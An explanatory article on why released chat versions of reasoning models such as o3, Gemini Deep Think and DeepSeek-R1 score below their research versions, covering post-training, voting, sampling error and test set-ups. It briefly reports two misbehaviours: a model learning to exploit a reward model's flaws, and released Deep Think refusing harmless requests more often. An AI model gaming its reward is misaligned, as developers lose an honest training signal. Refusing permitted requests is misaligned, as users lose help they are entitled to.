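# Why a chat-tuned reasoning model can score below its research version

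## From research model to chat product: the stages and the scores

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before answering. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and science. The scores in an announcement often come from a research version, the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) or configuration that the developer tested before turning it into a product. The public gets a chat version, which the developer has trained further for conversation and safety and made cheaper to run. The chat version scores lower on some benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, for instance, has one set of scores from its announcement and another from its release.

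Chat training may cause only part of the drop. Researchers call a loss from such training an alignment tax, meaning ability that a model loses when its developers train it to behave as they want. But the two versions usually differ in other ways, and chance affects benchmark scores more than developers acknowledge in most announcements. Separating these causes takes some knowledge of how developers build the models and compute the scores.

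### Building a reasoning model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, so their pipeline is one of the few that outsiders can inspect from end to end. Training the reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Pretraining and its extensions took roughly 47 of those days, and all later training took about nine. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Everything done to turn it into a good one is called post-training.

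The distinctive part of post-training for a reasoning model is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of it in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a base model this way, with no other post-training, to produce a research model called R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. An automatic check rewarded answers whose final result was correct, and a second reward of equal weight went to answers that put the reasoning and the result inside the right markers. The algorithm then scored each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the correct answers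 more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the group has no effect on training.

The same procedure applies a small penalty on KL divergence, which here measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a recent copy of itself. The penalty discourages sudden large changes, but Guo and colleagues replaced the copy every 400 steps, so the model could still end up far from its starting point over a long run.

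These rewards don't depend on whether a person can follow the reasoning, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. That is a problem for a product that shows its reasoning to customers, so DeepSeek turned to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues describe the motivation as "primarily product-driven". DeepSeek then ran another round of reinforcement learning, with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language. The checkpoint from that round generated about 600,000 reasoning examples, which were filtered for correctness. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks.

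Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that DeepSeek started again from the base model when it trained on these 800,000 examples. The weights of the public R1 therefore never went through the earlier rounds of reinforcement learning, and the results of those rounds reached them only through the examples.

Preference training comes next, because most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer that a program can check. Responses are scored by a reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which of two responses a judge would prefer. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, with another language model as the judge, and applied it only to the final summary to disturb the reasoning as little as possible. A separate reward model for safety, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", scored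 the entire output, including the reasoning. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure taught the model to exploit the reward model's flaws. Some developers don't use learned rewards at this stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt had a programmatic check, so there was no need for a reward model whose noise might obscure the training signal.

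Many products also need a cheaper model. Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another model's outputs. DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models on its 800,000 examples. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion.

The last stage is serving, which changes no weights but can still change the answers. A chat template wraps each message in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A system prompt puts the developer's standing instructions ahead of the conversation. An effort setting governs how long the model reasons. Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep it low, because Marjanović and colleagues found that enforcing a token budget on R1 cut costs significantly with minimal loss of accuracy. R1 kept poorly to a budget stated in the prompt, so the limit has to be enforced from outside the model or taught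 through further training.

Not all developers run these stages in DeepSeek's order, and the chat version need not be the research version with extra training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the stages for the Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters. The chat model branches off after the reasoning model's first round of supervised fine-tuning, before the reasoning model's preference training and reinforcement learning. It then trains on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, then on about 260,000 preference pairs with thinking switched off, and finally goes through its own reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the traces because they judged that typical chat users need quick, concise replies more than long deliberation. Both finished models come from the same earlier checkpoint, so a lower score for the chat model does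 not mean that it once scored as high as the finished reasoning model.

### Pass@1 and majority voting

The most common score is pass@1, the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single attempt. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, developers often run each question many times and average the results. If a model answers a question correctly in 48 of 64 attempts, its pass@1 on that question is 75%, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition whose 30 questions a year have become a standard test for reasoning models.

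Averaging makes the score estimate less variable without raising it, whereas majority voting usually raises the score. In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times, and only the most common answer counts. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method for chains of thought and reported large gains on all four models tested.

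Suppose a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. With five votes, the right answer wins if it gets three, four or five of them, which have chances of 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, or 68% in total. With 101 votes, the total is about 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, five votes lower its accuracy to 32%. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact formula for this two-answer case. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of votes grows, the right answer's chance of beating a rival approaches certainty if the model produces it more often than that rival, and zero if less often.

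A benchmark mixes questions the model usually gets right with questions it usually gets wrong. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Its pass@1 is 56%, but with 101 votes per question it scores about 79% without any change to the weights. Chen and colleagues found tasks on which accuracy first rose and then fell as votes were added, because the votes on hard questions converged on wrong answers.

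Majority voting raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME from 77.9% (pass@1) to 86.7%. A chat service would find it hard to use voting because it multiplies the computation needed for each reply and only works when a program can match and count the answers, which it can't do with essays or advice.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those it could have included, so its score has a sampling error, as an opinion poll's does. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for questions marked right or wrong as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. For a model that scores 75% on a 30-question contest with one attempt per question, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 30), or about 8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 90%.

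If a model always or never solves a given question, all 8 points of standard error come from the choice of questions. If its results vary between attempts, part of the error comes from that variation, and averaging repeated attempts can reduce only that part. In an example from Miller, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, even unlimited attempts would cut the variance by only two-thirds. On 30 questions, that still leaves a standard error of about 5 points, so an average over 64 attempts can look more precise than it is.

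Chance alone can change a model's score considerably. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that initializes the sampling. They found a spread of 5 to 15 points in scores on small contests such as the AIME, where one question is worth 3.3 points, and they recommend at least ten runs. Published error bars, where they exist, may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

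The uncertainty is larger when comparing two versions, because both scores have sampling error. If each version scores near 75% on a separate set of 30 questions, the gap must be about 22 points to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. A 5-point gap would need nearly 600 questions per version to meet the same threshold.

A less demanding remedy is to give both versions the same questions and analyse the difference question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) likens an unpaired analysis to comparing students who sat different years' exams, where the one with the higher mark may have had the easier paper. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to be told apart from single attempts without pairing. With pairing and averaging over repeated attempts, 2 to 4 points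 are enough. Pairing works best when the same questions are hard for both models, as one would expect of a research version and a chat version with the same base. It requires the results for each question, which a launch announcement with one percentage per benchmark does not supply.

### Five sources of a gap

A score gap too large to be due to chance can have five causes: the model and its size, post-training, test-time compute, exposure to the test's data, and the test set-up.

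A model's name is a poor guide to what the model is. All six of DeepSeek's distilled models have "DeepSeek-R1" in their names, although they started from other companies' base models and the smallest has less than 1/400 of R1's parameters. If there is an alignment tax, it would show up in post-training. Test-time compute includes both the number of attempts and the length of each, and a limit on length can make a model look less capable than it is. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores fell when they lowered the cap on output, because the models were cut off before reaching an answer.

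Exposure means that the training data contained the test questions or close variants of them. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested for it by showing models the first 80% of a problem's text and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced the correct answer to 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older benchmark, and to none in the 2025 AIME, which came out after the model did. DeepSeek tried to limit exposure by removing about six million mathematical texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a test, but Guo and colleagues concede that the filter would have missed paraphrases. Two versions built on one base share any exposure from pretraining, so exposure matters most when one of them had later training on similar problems, or when their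 scores come from different editions of a test.

The set-up includes the prompt, the chat template, the software that extracts the answer, and the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores varied by up to 15 points with temperature and by up to 8 when the same model ran on a different computing cluster. Tu and colleagues re-tested published checkpoints under uniform conditions. Open-RS3, a small model with a reported score of 46.7% on the 2024 AIME, scored 30.9%. On a different contest, an Nvidia model scored 6 points higher than its developers had reported. Each comparison used the same weights, so training did not cause these gaps. They may still have more than one cause, since the number of attempts and the prompt could both have changed.

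To isolate the effect of one of the five factors, a comparison must vary only that factor. The study of output diversity in Olmo 3 did this by inserting an empty thinking block at the start of each reply from the reasoning checkpoints, so that the same weights had to answer without a chain of thought. Any change in score then comes from losing the written reasoning. Comparing the finished reasoning model with the finished chat model is much less informative, because they differ in their training examples, their preference data and whether they reason at all. Measuring an alignment tax requires the reverse test, which changes the post-training and holds the reasoning budget, the questions and the set-up fixed.

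## OpenAI's o3 and Google's Deep Think: announced scores and product scores

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released a model of the same name in April 2025. On ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, the December version scored as high as 87.5%, while the released version scored 53% in the first round of outside tests. Google's Deep Think had a similar gap in the summer of 2025. An experimental version reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Eleven days after announcing that result, Google gave paying subscribers a version that reached only bronze on the same problems.

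These two cases are unusually well documented because both companies acknowledged that the product differed from the system that got the announced score, and outsiders tested both products. But neither company published a comparison that changes one factor at a time, so the causes can only be inferred from token counts, costs and remarks by staff.

### The preview's scores on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the second grid follows from the first by an unstated rule. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the best language model scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. An unreleased version of o3, which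 the foundation later called o3-preview, then scored 75.7%.

That score came from 100 "semi-private" tasks, which the foundation keeps unpublished so that it can detect models that have only learned the public ones. At OpenAI's direction, the foundation tested the model at two levels of compute. The model made 6 separate attempts, or samples, at each task in the lower-compute run and 1,024 in the higher-compute run, which raised the score to 87.5%.

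The token counts show what the extra money bought. The cheaper run used 33.5 million tokens and the expensive one 5.7 billion. Dividing each total by the number of tasks and samples gives the average length of one attempt:

- 33.5 million ÷ (100 × 6) ≈ 55,800 tokens
- 5.7 billion ÷ (100 × 1,024) ≈ 55,700 tokens

So in the expensive run the model made about 170 times as many attempts of the same length, rather than reasoning for longer in each, and the extra 11.8 points came from having more answers to choose from. The attempts did differ in length on the 400 public tasks, where the same division gives about 46,000 tokens per sample in the cheaper run and 23,000 in the expensive one. ARC Prize does not report how OpenAI turned 1,024 samples into a final answer. OpenAI could have used majority voting. ARC Prize guessed that the model searched through possible chains of thought, guided by a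 second model that evaluates them.

ARC Prize estimates that the o3 preview cost $26 per task with 6 samples and $4,560 with 1,024. It had to estimate because OpenAI never sold the preview. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* recounts that the foundation first put the more expensive run at about $3,000 per task, then at perhaps $30,000 after using the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, as a proxy. The current figures use the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The token counts are more certain, at about 335,000 per task in the cheaper run and 57 million in the expensive one. For comparison, the foundation had paid people roughly $5 per task.

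Even the cheaper run was therefore very different from a normal chat exchange. It took only 1.3 minutes per task, which a patient user might accept, but the model attempted each puzzle six times, and each attempt used a chain of thought about as long as a short book.

### The released model on the same tasks

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, with low, medium and high effort settings. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports the foundation's tests of the released model on the same 100 semi-private tasks.

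| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| o3-preview | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| Released o3 | medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3 | low effort | 41% |
| Released o3 | high effort | no valid score |

Chance does not explain a gap this large. The released model's medium score was 22.7 points below the preview's lower score, which would be about three and a half times the standard error of the difference even if the two versions had faced different sets of 100 tasks. Missing answers do not explain the gap either. At medium effort the model answered only 93 of the tasks, and the foundation marked the other seven wrong. The score would still have been only 60% if all seven had been right.

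The widest gap in the table, from 41% to 87.5%, is 46.5 points. About half of it comes from test-time compute, not chat training. Moving the released model from low to medium effort added 12 points, and moving the preview from 6 samples to 1,024 added 11.8, with no change to either model's weights. With 100 tasks, each of these gains is uncertain by several points. The other 22.7 points separate the released model at medium effort from the preview at 6 samples, which differ in model, training and compute.

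The foundation tried to score the released model at high effort, but the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and failed or timed out on the rest. It got 82% of those 37 right, which is close to the preview's result, but they were not a random sample. Faster answers were more often correct, and the unanswered tasks tended to be ones that models also failed at lower effort. The run therefore leaves the true score anywhere between about 30%, if every missing answer is counted as wrong, and about 93%, if every one is counted as right.

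The smaller o4-mini shows how misleading such a subset can be. At high effort it answered 29 tasks and got 89% of them right, so it appeared to beat o3, although it trailed o3 by 11 points at medium effort. The foundation kept both high-effort runs off its leaderboard. It also found that on the easier tasks, which o3 solved at both medium and high effort, high effort used more tokens to reach the same answers. Without the missing answers, we can't tell whether the extra reasoning would have helped on harder tasks.

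In June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that it describes as "designed to think longer". It charged more for o3-pro than for o3, so customers could pay extra for longer reasoning.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, doesn't help compare the versions. The released o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, states that scores below 5% are generally not meaningful because a model can reach them through chance matches. The foundation had forecast from early data that the preview might score under 30% on the benchmark, even with high compute.

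### Five differences between the two versions

With its April results, ARC Prize published a list of five changes since December, based on what OpenAI had told it. The production o3 is a different model from the preview. It has less test-time compute available, and it accepts images, where the preview handled only text. OpenAI had trained the preview on ARC tasks but did not train the released version on them directly, and it fine-tuned the released version for chat and product use. All five changes could affect the score, but some are more plausible explanations of a 23-point drop than others.

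If the released o3 is a much smaller model than the one tested, that alone could explain the whole gap in scores, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm its size without parameter counts from the company. In a post on X quoted by BusinessGhana, the foundation wrote that all the released "compute tiers" of o3 were smaller than the version it had tested. That could refer to the number of parameters or to the amount of computation per answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model is smaller overall and has a different architecture, but the foundation's own analysis mentions neither size nor architecture.

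Image input is the weakest candidate explanation. Although the puzzles look visual, the preview solved them as text, and adding image input doesn't obviously make a model worse at reading a grid of numbers. Training on images could have indirectly weakened reasoning by taking up capacity or training time that would otherwise have gone to it, but ARC Prize offers no evidence on this either way.

Compute is a much more likely explanation, because the foundation's own figures show that changes in compute moved scores by about 12 points at a time. OpenAI indicated that the preview's level of compute was not available in the product and that users should not expect identical results. Its launch post also reports that o3's performance "keeps climbing" if the model is allowed to think for longer (OpenAI, 2025). However, there is no run of the released model with six samples per task, each allowed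 56,000 tokens. If such a run had scored in the seventies, the other four differences would explain little of the gap.

The training data may matter just as much. In December the foundation said that OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set, which the April analysis describes less precisely as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". None of the 100 test tasks are in that set, so the preview had not been trained on the answers, but it had been trained on puzzles in the same format, built from similar ideas. The released model probably had some indirect exposure, since ARC tasks are widely available online, but no deliberate training on them.

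Other entries on the leaderboard give a rough idea of how much practice on ARC puzzles helps. ARChitects, a system built for the foundation's 2024 contest, scored 56.0% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly more than the released o3 at medium effort. In December 2024 ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could reach 81% on its private test set. These programs had far less general ability than o3, so methods designed for this one kind of puzzle can evidently make up for much of that difference. On the other hand, the preview shows no clear sign of having memorized public material. It scored 82.8% on the 400 public evaluation tasks with 6 samples, 7 points more than on the semi-private ones, but with only 100 semi-private tasks a difference of that size could easily be chance. Testing a version of the preview without the ARC training would have shown decisively how much that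 training helped, but the foundation wrote in December 2024 that it had not yet done so.

The foundation lists chat tuning last and describes it neutrally, saying it "introduces different strengths and weaknesses". OpenAI says the released model follows instructions better, should feel more natural and conversational, and can search the web, run code and work with images in ChatGPT. No published o3 result compares the model before and after the chat training, so it is plausible but untested that some of this training displaced skill at abstract puzzles.

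Tuning can also change how much compute a model uses, so the two overlap in a way not shown in the list. OpenAI trained the released model to decide when to use tools and to produce answers in the right format, "typically in under a minute". If a model learns to stop early, its scores on hard puzzles may fall because it reasons less, even though it could still solve them with more time. A test that forced it to continue would distinguish this from a real loss of ability. The effort setting is a crude version of that test, and the 12-point gap between low and medium effort suggests that at least some of the ability remained.

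### FrontierMath: 25% and 10%

A similar dispute arose in the same months over a second benchmark, FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI. It consists of hundreds of original mathematics problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate work to research, with answers short enough for a program to check. At the December 2024 launch, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every model then available scored below 2% and that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

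BusinessGhana quotes Epoch's three possible explanations. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, which is the software that supplies a model's tools and controls when the model must answer, or it may have used more test-time compute. The problems may also have differed, because OpenAI's figure could come from an edition with 180 problems, while Epoch used a later one with 290.

The later edition probably kept most of the earlier one's problems. If so, the change of problems can't explain the whole difference in scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the same model then failed all 110 additional problems, it would still score about 15% on the full 290.

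The scaffold can greatly affect a model's score on problems like these. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a scaffold in which the model can write and run Python programs of up to 30 seconds each. The model must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and it gets no credit if it reaches a million without submitting. The same model would probably score higher with a scaffold that allowed longer-running programs or several attempts in parallel.

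OpenAI's December announcement included two FrontierMath scores for o3, a detail most headlines left out, and the lower score matched what Epoch later measured. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said in an online comment that one score was 10% or less and the other was 25% or more. Epoch did not know what the higher score represented, but Glazer suggested some combination of extreme compute, tools, scaffolding and majority voting. If the lower score came from more ordinary settings, the released model did about as well as the preview had under comparable conditions, and there is no drop to attribute to chat training.

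OpenAI's smaller o3-mini supports this reading. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when prompted to use Python. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that Epoch got 11% with its own scaffold. Both tested a model with the same name at the same effort setting, and the gap was larger than o3's. Glazer, who had seen the reasoning from the high-scoring run, described it as extremely long, with an internal dialogue in which the model caught many of its own errors. Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get that level of performance from the model.

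Some critics suspected another cause: OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems, which would have inflated the December score if OpenAI had trained on them. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, a fact Epoch disclosed only after the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, owns them, and has the statements and solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI's later *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports no statistically significant difference between OpenAI models' scores on the problems OpenAI had and those it did not. This is reassuring about the models Epoch could test, but it is weaker evidence about the December version, whose 25% score Epoch never reproduced.

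The absolute scores also call for some caution. Both the 25% and the 10% come from an uncorrected version of FrontierMath, in which a model could solve a problem and still be marked wrong. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Such errors alone would not favor OpenAI's test over Epoch's.

Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in a livestream that the production o3 was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed than the December version, and might show "disparities" on benchmarks as a result. Zhou said the optimizations made the model cheaper and more useful in general, and shortened the wait for an answer. This confirms that OpenAI knowingly gave up some benchmark performance for these benefits. But "optimized" could equally mean chat training, a smaller model or shorter reasoning, and Zhou emphasized cost and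 waiting time.

### Deep Think: gold in July, bronze in August

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for pre-university students with six problems worth seven points each. On July 21, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind system had solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 of 42 points. The contest's coordinators graded its solutions by the same criteria as the students'. The system worked in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' 4.5-hour limit.

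Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and can combine them before answering. For the IMO, Google trained a version of it with new reinforcement learning methods on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, gave it access to a collection of high-quality solutions, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

On August 1 Google released Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan, with a fixed number of prompts per day. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* calls the release a "variation" of the gold-medal model. The original "takes hours to reason about complex math problems", while the released version is faster and more practical for daily use. The released version reached bronze level on the 2025 IMO in Google's internal tests. Google gave the original model to a small group of mathematicians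 and academics.

The shared name immediately caused confusion. Logan Kilpatrick of Google first announced that the gold-medal model was now in the app, then posted a "quick correction" saying that it was a faster variation (Willison, 2025). In September, Google reported that an "advanced version" of Deep Think had achieved another gold-medal performance, at a university programming contest. Breuer (2025) described the app's version as "lightweight".

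Google's gold-medal system took up to 4.5 hours, and Google described the released version as "faster" without giving its time. This difference makes reasoning time the obvious first explanation to consider for the gap in scores. OpenAI disclosed even less about how the production o3's budget compared with the preview's.

Google describes the released version's training in almost the same words as the original's. Like the July announcement, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data and a collection of solutions. It does not mention the IMO hints, which may have given the July system an additional advantage. The product also went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and safety work. It refused harmless requests more often than the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro, a typical side effect of safety training.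 Google does not say whether the gold-medal version went through the same stages, so chat training remains a possible cause of the product's lower score.

The model card lists the product's IMO score as 60.7%, or about 25.5 of 42 points, against 83.3% for the gold-medal system. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%. Both 2.5 Pro and the released Deep Think are chat products, yet the 29-point gap between them is larger than the 23-point gap between the released Deep Think and the gold-medal system. The true gap between the two products is probably even larger, because Google counted a single attempt for Deep Think, while the figure for 2.5 Pro came from an outside test that selected the best of 32 answers. Some of the 29 points must be due to Deep Think's additional mathematical training, and the rest to parallel reasoning and longer thinking. A chat-tuned model can therefore improve a great deal on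 these problems with more training or computation.

Six problems are a very small test, and the difficulty of these six was oddly distributed. Epoch AI points out that five were easy to medium by IMO standards and one was extremely hard, and that every gold-medal system solved the first five and scored no points on the sixth. The difference between gold and bronze was 9.5 points across five problems, less than the value of one and a half problems. Epoch did not consider the 61% particularly informative in either direction.

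Epoch tested only the released version of Deep Think. Google commissioned the work, but Epoch kept editorial control. Its staff typed 350 FrontierMath problems into the Gemini app by hand. Although this was the "lightweight" version, it scored 29% on the main set and 10% on the hardest tier, both records at the time. It failed two difficult problems from the 2024 IMO in all ten attempts at each. Epoch had no access to the gold-medal system from July, so it could not tell whether that system would have solved them.

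Those tests also show how a chat product can lose points without being worse at mathematics. Epoch asked for answers as short Python programs. Deep Think sometimes left out the program, wrote it twice, or returned the wrong type of object, even though it had clearly found the right answer. Epoch gave credit in those cases, which raised Deep Think's score on the main set by 3 percentage points. Epoch also retried up to ten times when the app returned nothing, whereas ARC Prize had marked o3's missing answers wrong.

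### Did chat training weaken the models?

The simplest explanation for both cases is that chat tuning made a strong research model worse. Some evidence supports this. ARC Prize's list includes chat tuning, an OpenAI employee warned that optimizing for real-world use could lower benchmark scores, and the released Deep Think has at least one side effect of safety training. The published record doesn't rule out a loss of several points or more from chat tuning.

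But published figures support the other explanation, that the product was a different system with less time to think. On ARC-AGI-1, changing the amount of compute changed the preview's score by about 12 points and the released model's by about as much. OpenAI had also trained the preview on ARC puzzles, and the product was a different model, possibly a smaller one. On FrontierMath, the released o3 roughly matched the lower of the two scores that OpenAI had published for the preview, and the gap between OpenAI's test and Epoch's was even larger for o3-mini. Google said that its gold-medal system took hours and its product did not. These differences could account for the gaps even if chat training had not lowered scores at all, and they likely caused most of the drop. The size of any alignment tax in o3 or Deep Think is unknown.

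Later models released as products have surpassed all of these scores. Willison quotes a December 2025 note in which ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, at $11.64 per task. That is better than o3-preview's best result, at roughly 1/390 of its estimated cost. Chat training may still lower scores, since a version of GPT-5.2 Pro without it might have scored higher. But the result shows that whatever held the released o3 at 53% was not a lasting limit on models that people can chat with.

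Differences in test set-up still produce large score gaps. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark in which the model has to explore interactive environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With software that also preserves its internal reasoning state between requests, it scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher-scoring run used a lower effort setting and cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. The 37-point difference between the same model's two scores is larger than the gap between the released o3 at medium effort and the preview with 1,024 samples.

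## DeepSeek-R1: reasoning scores at each step toward a readable assistant

*DeepSeek-R1* gives benchmark scores for five checkpoints: R1-Zero, the research model; three intermediate versions, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3; and R1, the assistant DeepSeek released in January 2025. OpenAI and Google published scores for their research versions and their products, but not for the steps in between.

All five checkpoints started from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so they have the same number of parameters. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens and averaged scores over repeated attempts instead of taking votes. A smaller model, fewer attempts or a different set of questions could each explain part of o3's drop, but not the differences between these checkpoints. The checkpoints differ mainly in their post-training.

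### R1-Zero's strengths and faults

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and the right format, and gave it no instructions about how to reason, to see what would develop without them. During training, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, and from about 55% to 90% on the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems.

The chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted words that often accompany checking and second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found them five to seven times as common as before. "Wait" hardly appeared in the first 4,000 steps and became frequent only after step 8,000. DeepSeek had not fine-tuned the model on examples of this behavior. Guo and colleagues argue that human examples might have hindered it, because the solutions people write often leave out reflection and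 checking. If so, the later stages risked weakening the behavior, since they began with examples that people had edited.

Older accounts of R1 give R1-Zero's AIME score as 71.0%, the figure in the first version of the paper, from January 2025. The 77.9% comes from the revised version, which *Nature* published after peer review that September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes the *Nature* paper as an update of the January preprint. The revision also raised R1-Zero's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, from 73.3% to 75.8%. R1's scores on both tests stayed the same, so its lead over R1-Zero on the AIME shrank from 8.8 points to 1.9. The revised scores don't support the conclusion that the readable model was clearly better at this contest, though that was a reasonable reading of the first version.

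R1-Zero would have made a poor product. Its outputs mixed English and Chinese, which made them hard to decipher, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. DeepSeek suggests the mixing may come from the base model's training data, which is mostly in those two languages. After reasoning, R1-Zero also gave only the final answer, with no explanation for the user.

R1-Zero was also weak at general writing. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges replies to open-ended requests against those of a reference model, it won 24.7% of the comparisons. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, won 70.0%. DeepSeek showed the judge only the final summary, which for R1-Zero was a bare answer, so R1-Zero may have lost some comparisons it could have won if the judge had seen its reasoning.

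R1-Zero had a more surprising weakness on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions about things like length and format. It scored 46.6%, compared with 58.6% for the base model before any post-training. Training on correct answers had apparently lowered the instruction-following score by 12 points. This is an alignment tax in reverse, in which a model becomes less useful as an assistant while it learns to reason.

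### Scores from Dev1 to R1

The table shows some of DeepSeek's results. CNMO 2024 is a Chinese national mathematics olympiad for high-school students. LiveCodeBench and Codeforces use problems from programming contests, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing. ArenaHard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model to judge open-ended replies. All scores are percentages except those for Codeforces, which are ratings similar to those used in chess.

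| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
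| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
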